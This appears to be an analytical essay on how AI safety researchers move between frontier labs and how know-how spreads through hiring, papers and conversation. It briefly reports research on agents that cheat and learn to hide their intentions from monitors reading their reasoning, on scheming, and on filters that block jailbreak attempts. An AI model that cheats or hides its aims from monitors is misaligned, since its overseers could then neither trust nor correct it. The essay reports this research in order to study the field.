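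Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in retention is too small to mean much. If Anthropic had hired 200 people in the period (an invented number), 160 would have stayed. Five more departures would have cut its retention rate from 80% to 77.5%, slightly below DeepMind's. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are hard to assess because they have short histories and relatively small headcounts. SignalFire left the newer labs out of its analysis of longer stays for lack of data.

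The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance than some of the comparisons with Meta. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately, so Meta's figure covers the whole company, including many people who don't work on AI research. All the figures predate the summer of 2025, when Meta made very large offers to researchers at other labs.

If Anthropic both attracts more people from its rivals and keeps its own staff for longer, new hires will bring it know-how from OpenAI and DeepMind, while few people will take Anthropic's methods to those labs.

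### Are AI staff gathering in fewer companies?

Li and colleagues studied the wider market, using a method similar to that of Wang and colleagues. They searched job titles and descriptions for 213 terms related to AI. They recorded a move whenever someone left an AI-related job at one listed company for a job at another. They did this separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and left out moves between regions.

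To measure how unevenly companies shared these recruits, they used the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if every company hires the same number of people, and close to 1 if one company out of many hires everyone. For n companies whose numbers of recruits are x₁, x₂ and so on, with an average of x̄,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

G is the average difference in number of recruits between two companies picked at random, where the same company may be picked twice, divided by twice the average number of recruits per company. Suppose four companies hire 1, 1, 2 and 6 people. The average number of recruits is 2.5 and the average difference is 2, so G = 2 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.4.

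Hiring of people leaving AI jobs became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The top tenth of companies took 55.8% of these recruits in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022, while the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly recruits are spread across companies, rose from 0.602 to 0.785. AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth took about 83% and the Gini coefficient stayed near 0.885.

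Some of the increase may reflect the growth of AI work. The calculation excludes companies that hired nobody. When few people had AI jobs, many of the companies it included probably hired only one or two people each, which would have made the distribution look fairly equal. As the number of moves grew, large employers could hire many more people than small ones.

Li and colleagues also found that past success in hiring predicts future hiring more strongly in AI than in other work. Their estimates for the United States imply that a company with ten times as many past AI recruits as another would attract about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times as many for other work. This could be because good researchers want to work with other good researchers, or because some companies have always had more money and better projects.

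The leading companies change more often in AI than in other fields. Li and colleagues identified them with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts many people from other high-scoring companies. In each round of the calculation, a company passes on 85% of its score to the companies its departing staff joined, in proportion to how many went to each. The method shares the remaining 15% equally among all companies, and the rounds continue until the scores settle. The leading companies, or core, are those in the top tenth by score in a given region and year.

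On average, 72.6% of the core companies in the American AI network were still in the core a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other work. The figures were 66.9% and 91.0% in Europe, and 32.0% and 79.8% in Southeast Asia. These rates measure how often companies keep a central position, not how long their employees stay. Each year, 3.6% of the American companies outside the AI core entered it, compared with 1.1% for other work.

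Part of this difference is probably also due to chance. There are far fewer moves out of AI jobs than out of other jobs, so a handful of recruits can determine whether a company is in the core. Even so, the results suggest that a small group of companies can take a growing share of AI staff while the group's membership changes. Anthropic's rise and the fall in DeepMind's ratio look like a similar process.

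But the study can't confirm this, because it covers only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and it counts DeepMind as part of its parent company, Alphabet. Its definition of AI work is also very broad. The ten most central American companies in 2022 included Walmart, General Motors and JPMorgan Chase.

Companies that rose sharply in the network were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that did not. One possible explanation is that new recruits brought know-how. Another is that better business prospects attracted both investors and staff. The study cannot separate these explanations.

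### Safety researchers are missing from the counts

None of these datasets separates safety researchers from other AI staff, and nobody seems to have published a 2026 count of safety researchers' moves between labs. Job titles make such a count difficult. For example, Zeki's data includes "members of technical staff", a title that doesn't show whether someone works on safety or on making models faster.

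The closest figure is an older estimate from one former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of future human-level AI remained. The estimate covers departures from one lab and includes no matching count of arrivals or full record of where people went.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) claims more broadly that safety researchers tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or return. Well-known departures fit this description, but a safety researcher who resigns in protest gets much more attention than one who quietly joins OpenAI. The paper also predicts that safety insights from Anthropic and other newer companies will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. This doesn't follow from the moves alone, because know-how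 could also reach OpenAI in ways other than hiring.

Figures for AI staff in general are a poor substitute for figures on safety researchers. If these researchers care more than other engineers about how a lab handles risk, their moves could favor Anthropic even more heavily. But safety teams are small, so the breakup of one team could change the ratio for a whole year.

Errors in public profiles also matter more in a small group. Jackson mentions two engineers who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but had not updated their profiles. If a dataset missed two of the ten people who moved from Lab B to Lab A in the earlier example, the ratio would rise from 8:1 to 10:1. Recent moves are especially easy to miss. Li and colleagues ended their study in 2022 partly because their records of later moves were less complete.

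Even in a complete count of the people who moved, a researcher who led a lab's work on alignment training would add one to the total, the same as a recruit who spent six months on an unrelated project.

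## Case histories of safety researchers who changed labs

Case histories make it possible to compare what a researcher worked on at one lab with what they and their new colleagues published at the next. Learning from human preferences and interpretability suit this approach because a few people did much of the early work and most of them have since changed employers.

### Learning from human preferences

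In 2017 three researchers from OpenAI and three from DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify in code, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. As in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which grew out of this work, a second model learns to predict the choices, and the system practises whatever the second model scores highly. If the scores for two clips add up to S₁ and S₂, the second model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

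P = e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂).

For example, P is about 73% with totals of 3 and 2. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

| Author | Lab in 2017 | Later employers | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center, US government | Board of the OpenAI Foundation (September 2026) |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI, Anthropic | Leads alignment research at Anthropic (January 2026) |
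| Tom Brown | OpenAI | Google Brain, OpenAI again, Anthropic | In charge of computing at Anthropic (2025) |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Anthropic | Chief executive of Anthropic (2026) |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | None | Chief AGI scientist at DeepMind (2025) |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | None known | Research at DeepMind (2018) |

Three of the six ended up at Anthropic. Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 in an oversight role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the company and the non-profit above it. That non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, says he sits on its board and safety committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

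OpenAI was the first of these labs to apply the method to language models. In a 2019 paper, a team led by Daniel Ziegler used it to steer a small model, and in a 2020 paper, a team led by Nisan Stiennon used it to train models to summarise text. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. Around the end of 2020, Amodei and Brown left to start Anthropic, and Christiano left for the non-profit sector. Around the same time, Leike arrived from DeepMind to lead OpenAI's alignment work.

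By the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both had a version of RLHF for general-purpose assistants. OpenAI's paper appeared in March and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* in April, and Amanda Askell was an author of both. Anthropic must have started before the March paper came out, because five or six weeks is far too short to read one paper and produce the other. Its researchers could draw on their own experience at OpenAI, but they could also read the 2020 paper, like anyone else, so the dates don't show how much Anthropic owed to what its founders remembered.

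Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 paper at OpenAI, had already joined DeepMind when Leike left. In 2022 Irving was the senior author of DeepMind's paper on Sparrow, a chatbot trained partly on human preferences, and he later became chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. The Sparrow paper's lead author, Amelia (Mia) Glaese, moved to OpenAI and now runs its safety teams. Over about seven years, people with experience of the method moved in both directions between OpenAI and DeepMind.

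Meta, by comparison, had hired none of the six authors when it used RLHF for its Llama 2 models, released in July 2023, after collecting more than a million human comparisons. By then, published papers were evidently enough for a well-funded lab to reproduce the method. Anthropic used RLHF over a year earlier, which may reflect its founders' head start or just how much they cared about the problem.

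### Interpretability

Chris Olah worked on interpretability at Google Brain (a Google lab that merged with DeepMind in 2023), then at OpenAI from 2018, and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. At Google, he and his colleagues developed ways to picture what a single neuron in an image model detects, by adjusting random noise until the neuron responded as strongly as possible. *Zoom In* (2020), from his time at OpenAI, examined circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that do a job together. One circuit combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels into a detector for cars. At Anthropic, he and his colleagues extended this approach to language models, beginning with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

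Neel Nanda co-wrote that last paper. He left Anthropic in 2022, worked independently for a while, and joined DeepMind in 2023, where he came to lead the interpretability team. In its first big project under him, the team looked for circuits in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla was much larger than the models in the 2021 paper, but the approach was recognisably the same.

In 2023 and 2024, all three labs published work on sparse autoencoders, which are a way of breaking up a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Let x be the list of numbers that represents this activity at one point in the model. The autoencoder approximates it as

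x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. Training minimises

(error in the approximation)² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …),

where λ sets the size of a penalty that keeps most of the f's at zero. Otherwise the autoencoder could explain every input with a mixture of thousands of concepts, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

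Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) made sparse autoencoders famous. The method uses a penalty to keep most feature activations at zero, but the penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. In April 2024, Nanda's team at DeepMind published a fix that estimates separately whether a concept is present and how strongly. In June, OpenAI researchers dropped the penalty and kept only a fixed number of the largest activations.

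Nanda's move probably didn't bring sparse autoencoders to DeepMind, since he had left Anthropic more than a year before its paper on them came out. A group outside the big labs, led by Hoagy Cunningham, published nearly the same method a few weeks before Anthropic did. Both groups built on a public Anthropic paper from 2022 that described the underlying problem. Nanda could bring skill in this kind of analysis and a sense of which problems were worth attacking, neither of which is easy to see in a list of publications.

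In March 2025, DeepMind's team also reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at spotting harmful requests, and said it would put less work into them. Because the team published this negative result, rival labs could learn about it without hiring any of its researchers.

### The founding of Anthropic

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) gives the usual explanation, that they feared OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied leaving because of commercialisation or OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to develop AI and whether he could trust the company's leaders, and that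 it was more productive to start something with people he trusted than to argue with someone else's vision.

Those who moved included people who had built large models as well as people who had worked on safety. Brown was lead author on the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. Anthropic therefore started with model-building know-how that would have been very hard to get from papers alone.

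OpenAI's safety research continued. Leike joined from DeepMind in January 2021, which replaced part of what OpenAI had lost. The RLHF paper came out 14 months later, with several authors who had worked on the 2020 summarisation project.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power.

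The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), asked whether people could supervise systems cleverer than themselves. As a stand-in for people, it used a weak model. The weak model labelled examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learned from the labels. Let W be the weak model's accuracy, S the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels, and A its accuracy when it learns from the weak model's labels. The share of the gap recovered is

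(A − W) / (S − W).

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 84% when trained on the weak model's answers, the strong model has recovered 80% of the gap. The team got close to this figure on standard language tasks when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, with some changes to the training. The method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

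Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike followed within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). OpenAI then dissolved the team. Sutskever wrote publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and a month later he founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike, however, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. Lazzaro cites earlier reporting in Fortune that OpenAI never delivered the resources it had promised, which supports Leike's complaint.

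Leike's new job at Anthropic sounded almost the same as his old one, so Anthropic had in effect hired the leader of a rival's research programme along with its agenda. He announced that his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, ways of supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, and automating alignment research.

Fortune (2024) names eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including the co-founder John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. The list comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned over safety, and it doesn't show that the others left for the same reasons. Schulman said he was going to Anthropic to focus on alignment and do more hands-on technical work, and not because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI.

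Leike, Schulman and Uesato were soon working together again, and co-wrote a 2025 Anthropic paper on whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Uesato had worked at DeepMind before OpenAI, so he brought experience from two of Anthropic's rivals.

### OpenAI's later departures

Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the team that researched policies for how models should behave, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. Several families had sued after relatives took their own lives following conversations with chatbots. At Anthropic she reports to Leike.

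Much of what Vallone knows probably comes from seeing how models handled these conversations and which remedies failed. The ΔR for this knowledge in the payoff model is probably small or even negative, since a suicide linked to any chatbot is likely to bring lawsuits and regulation for every lab. That reasoning doesn't apply to what she learned from working on GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning models, which she must also have taken with her.

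OpenAI also broke up its mission alignment team in early 2026. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and its seven employees moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. (The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) The Next Web misleadingly calls this team Superalignment's successor. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, which is much broader than technical research on controlling superintelligent systems.

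Achiam announced in July that he was leaving OpenAI altogether. According to *OpenAI再失一名元老* (莊), he said that there was no particular reason, that he had been thinking about it for a long time, and that he could work for safe AI outside a frontier lab. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) reports that people in the industry saw his exit as a sign that commercial competition was eroding OpenAI's early ideals. They may be right about the company, but Achiam didn't give this as his reason.

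The same month, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen said integration would give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product. Heidecke's reasons for leaving are not public.

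By August the head of ethics and several business executives were leaving too. In Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), an unnamed source says people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That account is convenient for OpenAI and the story of a safety exodus is convenient for its rivals, but neither comes with evidence specifically about Heidecke or Achiam.

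### Moves away from Anthropic

Far fewer safety researchers are known to have gone from Anthropic to another frontier lab. Nanda worked independently between Anthropic and DeepMind. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, to lead its preparedness team, which it broke up later that year. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn, had co-written a 2023 Anthropic paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. He then worked at the UK institute before joining OpenAI. A count of direct moves between labs would miss both Nanda and Korbak.

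Schulman spent about six months at Anthropic before moving to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who was head of safety systems before Heidecke, went there from OpenAI. New companies can thus quickly bring together people with experience of several labs.

Others have left the frontier labs entirely. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on 9 February 2026. He was the lead author of its 2025 paper on constitutional classifiers, filters that block attempts to get dangerous information out of a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took his farewell letter to mean that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, but the letter is less specific. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our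 values govern our actions", and said this was true of himself and of society as well as of the company. He also warned of several interconnected crises, not just AI. NE Herald's *World in peril* (2026) describes commentators who suspected compromises on safety, but they were inferring details he had not given. Sharma planned to study poetry, so his expertise did not go to a rival lab.

Jacob Coxon's departure drew the most attention, although he specialised in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, rather than safety. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and, in a post on X, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had been at Anthropic for four months, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The headline of Huamani's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) gives his time there as three years, but the text makes clear that this figure covers both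 companies.

Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly develop AI beyond human level without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he expected the pressure to lead to cut corners. His resignation therefore shows how one insider views the race, but it is weak evidence of how Anthropic's safety practices compare with OpenAI's.

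### Why they moved

Researchers tend to give high-minded reasons for leaving in public, since few people announce that they are leaving for the money. A stated concern about safety is more convincing when acting on it cost the person money. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so attacking both companies was against his financial interest.

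It is much harder to tell whether people who went from OpenAI to Anthropic moved out of principle, for money, or for both. Leike publicly stated a clear grievance, but he also got a senior job at a fast-growing company that gives its staff shares. According to Lazzaro, experienced AI researchers and engineers could reportedly get packages worth up to $10 million in 2024. No comparable figures are public for safety researchers who changed labs.

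Weak-to-strong experiments require training large models many times, which few organisations outside the frontier labs can afford. A safety researcher who is refused computing power at one lab therefore has a strong reason to move to another lab instead of a university or non-profit. Achiam's belief that he could contribute from outside is more plausible for policy work, which needs less computing power.

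Colleagues probably influence these moves too. Vallone joined a team led by a former colleague, and Amodei gives trust in particular people as a reason for founding Anthropic. But few of these researchers have said publicly how much colleagues influenced them, and friends often have similar views about safety, so it is hard to tell whether they are following one another or reaching the same conclusion independently.

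A researcher's silence about a former lab is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's exit agreements once discouraged departing employees from criticising the company, and researchers may stay quiet to keep on good terms with former colleagues even when their contracts allow criticism.

A researcher's view of the danger also doesn't reliably predict where they will work. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. The day after Coxon's announcement, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry was not on track to reduce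 it to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI's board because he thought he could help there, and said this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. Carlsmith also joined a lab despite serious worries about the technology. These people disagree more about where they can do some good than about how dangerous AI is.

### What happened to the work left behind

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lists 12 authors, which makes it possible to track less famous researchers as well as prominent ones. At least seven had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024: Leike, Sutskever, Burns, Kirchner and Wu, as well as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had fired that April over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputes the allegation and says he had shared a document with outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive details.

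But at least three of the others, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar, were still publishing safety research at OpenAI in 2025. Baker and Gao helped show that a second model can read an AI agent's written reasoning and catch it cheating. They also found that training the agent to keep signs of cheating out of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. Joglekar led work on getting models to confess when they have broken instructions. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder paper came out a few weeks after the Superalignment team broke up, with Leike and Sutskever still listed as authors.

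Research projects therefore seem to survive the loss of a leader fairly well if some of the people who did the daily work remain, but the promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power and a separate team with direct access to the chief scientist did not survive. A lab can replace a manager within days, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when Saachi Jain, who already led safety teams there, became interim head of safety systems. It is harder to replace someone with enough standing to win arguments about resources.

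In at least one respect, Anthropic also gained less from these moves than OpenAI lost. The researchers knew OpenAI's systems well, but they had to learn how Anthropic's models and training systems worked before their experience could be of much use.

### Which cases become known

Coxon's post got more than 115 million views within about a day, although he had spent only four months at Anthropic and did not do safety research. Quieter moves get far less attention, so a collection of well-known cases overstates the share of moves made in protest and the role of senior people.

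Starting with a paper and following all its authors reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. This approach includes people such as Legg and Martic, who are not known to have moved. But the 2017 paper is famous because its method succeeded, and that success made its authors attractive to other employers. Researchers whose safety papers led to no further work may have changed jobs less often, or have left the field without anyone noticing.

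A fairer sample would include every author of a lab's safety papers from a given year. It would still leave out staff who write rules for a model's behaviour or investigate misuse, since much of their work never appears in a paper.

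## Insiders' accounts of what is shared before publication

Papers and job moves reveal researchers' knowledge only after a lab has published it or a new employer has used it. The main sources on what they knew earlier are lab employees and the people they talk to. In May 2026, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research estimated how much employees know that outsiders don't. His median guess was that he would learn about as much from working at a frontier lab as from seeing 2.5 months into the future.

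### The 2.5-month estimate

Shlegeris imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now and a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that normally comes with it. He asks what n would make the two equally useful for helping AI turn out well. He counts only the value of the information, not other benefits of the job, such as using the newest models for research.

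The result is not the average time a secret stays secret. The crystal ball would show him news about every lab, while the job would mostly show him the secrets of one. Suppose that one lab produces a share s of all the news that matters to him, and that its employees get this news L months early. If useful news arrives at a steady rate, the job is worth the same as a crystal ball with

n = s × L.

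If s were 30% (an invented figure), 2.5 months would mean a head start of about eight months on that lab's news. Some private information never becomes public, and the more of it there is, the shorter the head start needs to be.

The estimate also depends on what Shlegeris already knows. He talks to lab researchers all the time and hears many rumours, so 2.5 months is the value of what he still doesn't hear. A low number could mean that labs have few important secrets or that their secrets get out quickly. He favours the first explanation, at least for information relevant to safety.

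Shlegeris asked some lab employees for their own estimates, and their median view was similar to his. Their estimates are useful because they know secrets that he doesn't, but they can't know exactly what he has already heard. He doesn't say how many employees he asked, and he would like someone to do a proper survey. Employees don't know everything about their own company either. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's knowledge covers more than half of the gap between what an outsider like him knows and what the chief executive knows.

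### Safety practice

Shlegeris divides the private information into safety practice, model capabilities and algorithms. He ranks safety practice first, with character training as his main example. Employees know the training methods, which problems tend to come up and how their lab fixes them. He thinks the way a lab combines safety training with capability training could matter a lot for judging whether a model might scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

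He also wants to know how labs train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Suppose a lab rewards a model for final answers that sound careful. The same network writes the working, so it may learn to make that sound careful too, even without a reward for doing so. People who read the working to catch bad behaviour would then catch less of it. An outsider can't tell how serious this problem is without knowing how the lab trained the model.

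Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence of misalignment and whether they are likely to make good decisions under pressure. Outsiders find this hard to judge, even though it isn't strictly secret, and what someone learns about one company may not apply to another.

Lab staff disagree about how much this private information matters. Some whom Shlegeris knows have moderately changed their views on misalignment risk after learning how their company trains models and deals with problems. Others told him that it hadn't changed their views much.

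Replying to Shlegeris's post, one commenter asks why labs would guard character training so closely, since it seems less commercially sensitive than methods that make models more capable and there is a stronger moral case for publishing it. Another replies that labs are already fairly open about it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' personas and worked on an open implementation of character training.

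Shlegeris and this second commenter may both be right. A description of the desired behaviour doesn't reveal which training examples produced it, or how the lab kept later training from undoing it. Labs may also have commercial reasons to keep those details private. Customers probably choose a chatbot partly for its personality, and a lab that mixes character training with training for ability may struggle to explain one without revealing the other. In the steel industry payoff model's terms, this know-how could have more exclusive value than one would expect of safety research.

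### Model capabilities

Lab employees can use a model before the public knows what it can do. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months, until September 2024. Shlegeris would have liked to know about both sooner.

By May 2026 he thought this advantage had become small, because competition was pushing labs to release models soon after testing them. Anthropic published test results for a model called Mythos a month after its staff started using it, even though it had no plans then to release the model. Employees also don't always understand what they have. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who worked on it, and most staff at American labs seem not to have expected DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, to produce a model as good as V3.

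Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink further in the short term but warns that it could later grow a great deal. If one lab's AI systems speed up its own research and it pulls well ahead, it will have less reason to release its best models. Gossip might also stop, much as the aerospace engineers von Hippel interviewed stopped talking before a big contract. A two-month delay would then matter more, because much more would happen in that time.

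### Algorithms

Shlegeris considers algorithms the least important area. He points out that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the labs' private models, even though open-weight developers have less computing power and worse data. He also thinks that no publicly known change to the basic design of language models since GPT-1 in 2018 matters for understanding alignment. But he names a few exceptions, two of which directly concern what rival labs know about one another.

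The first is the Chinchilla scaling result, which DeepMind published in 2022. The computing power needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Earlier research at OpenAI had suggested spending most of any increase in C on a larger N. DeepMind found that N and D should grow at the same rate, so a lab with ten times the computing power should make each about 3.2 times as large. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew this before DeepMind published it. Outsiders could have used it to make better forecasts of AI progress.

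He doesn't say how they knew. Someone at DeepMind may have told them, but both companies were also well placed to discover the mistake themselves, because some of Anthropic's founders had led OpenAI's earlier scaling research. This is probably the best available example of an unpublished result known at rival labs, and even it doesn't show that anyone shared a secret.

His other example is the training method behind o1. The model writes out its reasoning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI was secretive about the method at first, and Shlegeris has heard that its staff wrongly assumed other labs already knew about it. If this is true, OpenAI kept an important secret for months and had a poor idea of what its rivals were doing, despite the gossip. Overestimating rivals could be dangerous, since it may lead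 a lab to rush to stay ahead of them.

### Who tells whom

The information Shlegeris gets from the safety community is usually employer-approved, but it can still be useful. Many employees want to keep him well informed without betraying their employer's trust, so they tell him a fair amount that isn't widely known but isn't an important commercial secret.

The apparent leaks Shlegeris hears come from researchers outside safety, but this doesn't prove that safety researchers are more discreet in general. They may be especially careful with him because he writes publicly about AI companies, and they may tell close friends more than they tell him.

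He also says he often gets great gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. This is some evidence that news travels between labs, though he doesn't say how much of it is about technical methods rather than launches, budgets or people. Employees may also feel freer to repeat rumours about a rival than to discuss their own employer, whose secrets they have agreed to keep.

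Other accounts suggest that rival researchers have plenty of opportunities to talk. A Wall Street Journal article, syndicated as Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025), reports that researchers from rival labs have lived in the same group houses in San Francisco. It describes them discussing papers that might hold clues to the next breakthrough, which is very different from exchanging trade secrets. It also describes researchers considering offers from Meta as "trading intel", but the intel seems to have been mostly about who else was going. The article covers sought-after AI researchers in general, not safety staff, and doesn't give the number who shared a house.

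The same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic researchers worked on floors with restricted access, often with the blinds drawn, and that Safe Superintelligence asked job candidates to leave their phones in a container that blocks signals. Employees also have fewer secrets to share outside work when their company limits what they know. According to Gizmodo, former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen said the company separated information into different internal chat spaces, and that he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to its own staff.

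### Warnings about leaks by conversation

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that American labs' key ideas could be stolen without an elaborate spying operation, because people talked about them at San Francisco parties and outsiders could look through office windows. He said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. He thought many of these ideas could be passed on in a short conversation.

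Aschenbrenner had seen one lab from the inside, but he was also arguing for much stricter security and government involvement, and he didn't name any leaked method or anyone who had leaked one. He predicted that key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. That period is now over, and Chinese labs have adopted many of the leading methods. This doesn't confirm his prediction, because they could have learned a lot from papers and released products. His comparison with trading firms suggests that firms can control what their employees tell competitors. People at these firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets.

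Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examined the problem more systematically in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They consulted 20 experts in AI and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts judged which attack methods would work for adversaries ranging from an amateur with $1,000 to the world's most capable governments.

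Workshop participants considered human sources the most serious threat. Stealing a trained model means copying a huge file, but some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences. Participants said that the attention mechanism, the central idea in today's language models, was simple enough to leak through a conversation at a party. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much less likely to leak this way.

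Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also explain how people can give away secrets unintentionally. AI researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. At a conference dinner, a skilful questioner can start with a published paper and gradually move on to the lab's actual methods. The experts judged that even the least capable attackers could feasibly get secrets from former employees.

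These are judgements about what could happen. The researchers didn't count leaks, and they describe this kind of questioning without giving a real case from an AI lab. Security experts are also paid to imagine attacks. The study makes a good case that important ideas could pass between labs in conversation, but it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

### Do the labs know things that the public doesn't?

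Shlegeris thinks that, as far as anyone can tell, relatively little knowledge is common inside the labs but unknown outside them. If researchers at rival labs regularly shared secrets, there should be a body of such knowledge. He says an employee mainly learns the secrets of one company and has to wait like everyone else to learn about the others.

A commenter has the opposite impression, that labs have kept many trade secrets from public research and that much more know-how flows between labs than from labs to open-source developers. But the commenter can't reconcile this with the claim that open models are nearly as good as private ones. The commenter suggests that open models may be learning more from private models' outputs than Shlegeris allows, that they may be worse than they seem, or that the secrets may not matter much.

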